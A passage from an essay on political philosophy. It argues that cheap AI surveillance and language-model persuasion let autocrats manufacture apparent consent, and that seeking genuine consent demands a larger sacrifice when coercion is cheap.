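Rulers with nothing to fear may still want approval. Many people in dictator games shared money with strangers who could not refuse, and there is no reason to think everyone in power is different from them. But there are easier ways to get approval than offering fair terms.

Beraja and colleagues summarise earlier research as a history of three kinds of autocracy. The first kept people obedient by brute force, and the second by propaganda and censorship. The third uses AI to monitor and predict behaviour, then steers each person with targeted rewards and penalties. The second and third can produce much apparent consent without changing the terms of the deal. If a language model can write a personal message to every citizen for a few pence, persuasion will usually cost less than sharing half the output.

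Surveillance also makes approval less informative. People who know that the police are watching will praise the government whatever they think of it, so a ruler cannot tell loyalty from caution. That may not matter to a ruler who only wants praise, but one who wants to know whether people accept the terms would have to let them complain safely, organise and say no, and so give up some of the control that the technology offers.

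That would be an unusual choice, and a strategic adviser would have trouble justifying it. The ruler would be acting on a belief that people ought to consent to the terms they live under. The belief doesn't depend on the cost of guards, but acting on it requires a larger sacrifice when guards are cheaper. In Gauthier's society, a conscientious master has to persuade the others to give up 20 when coercion is expensive, and 39 when it is cheap.
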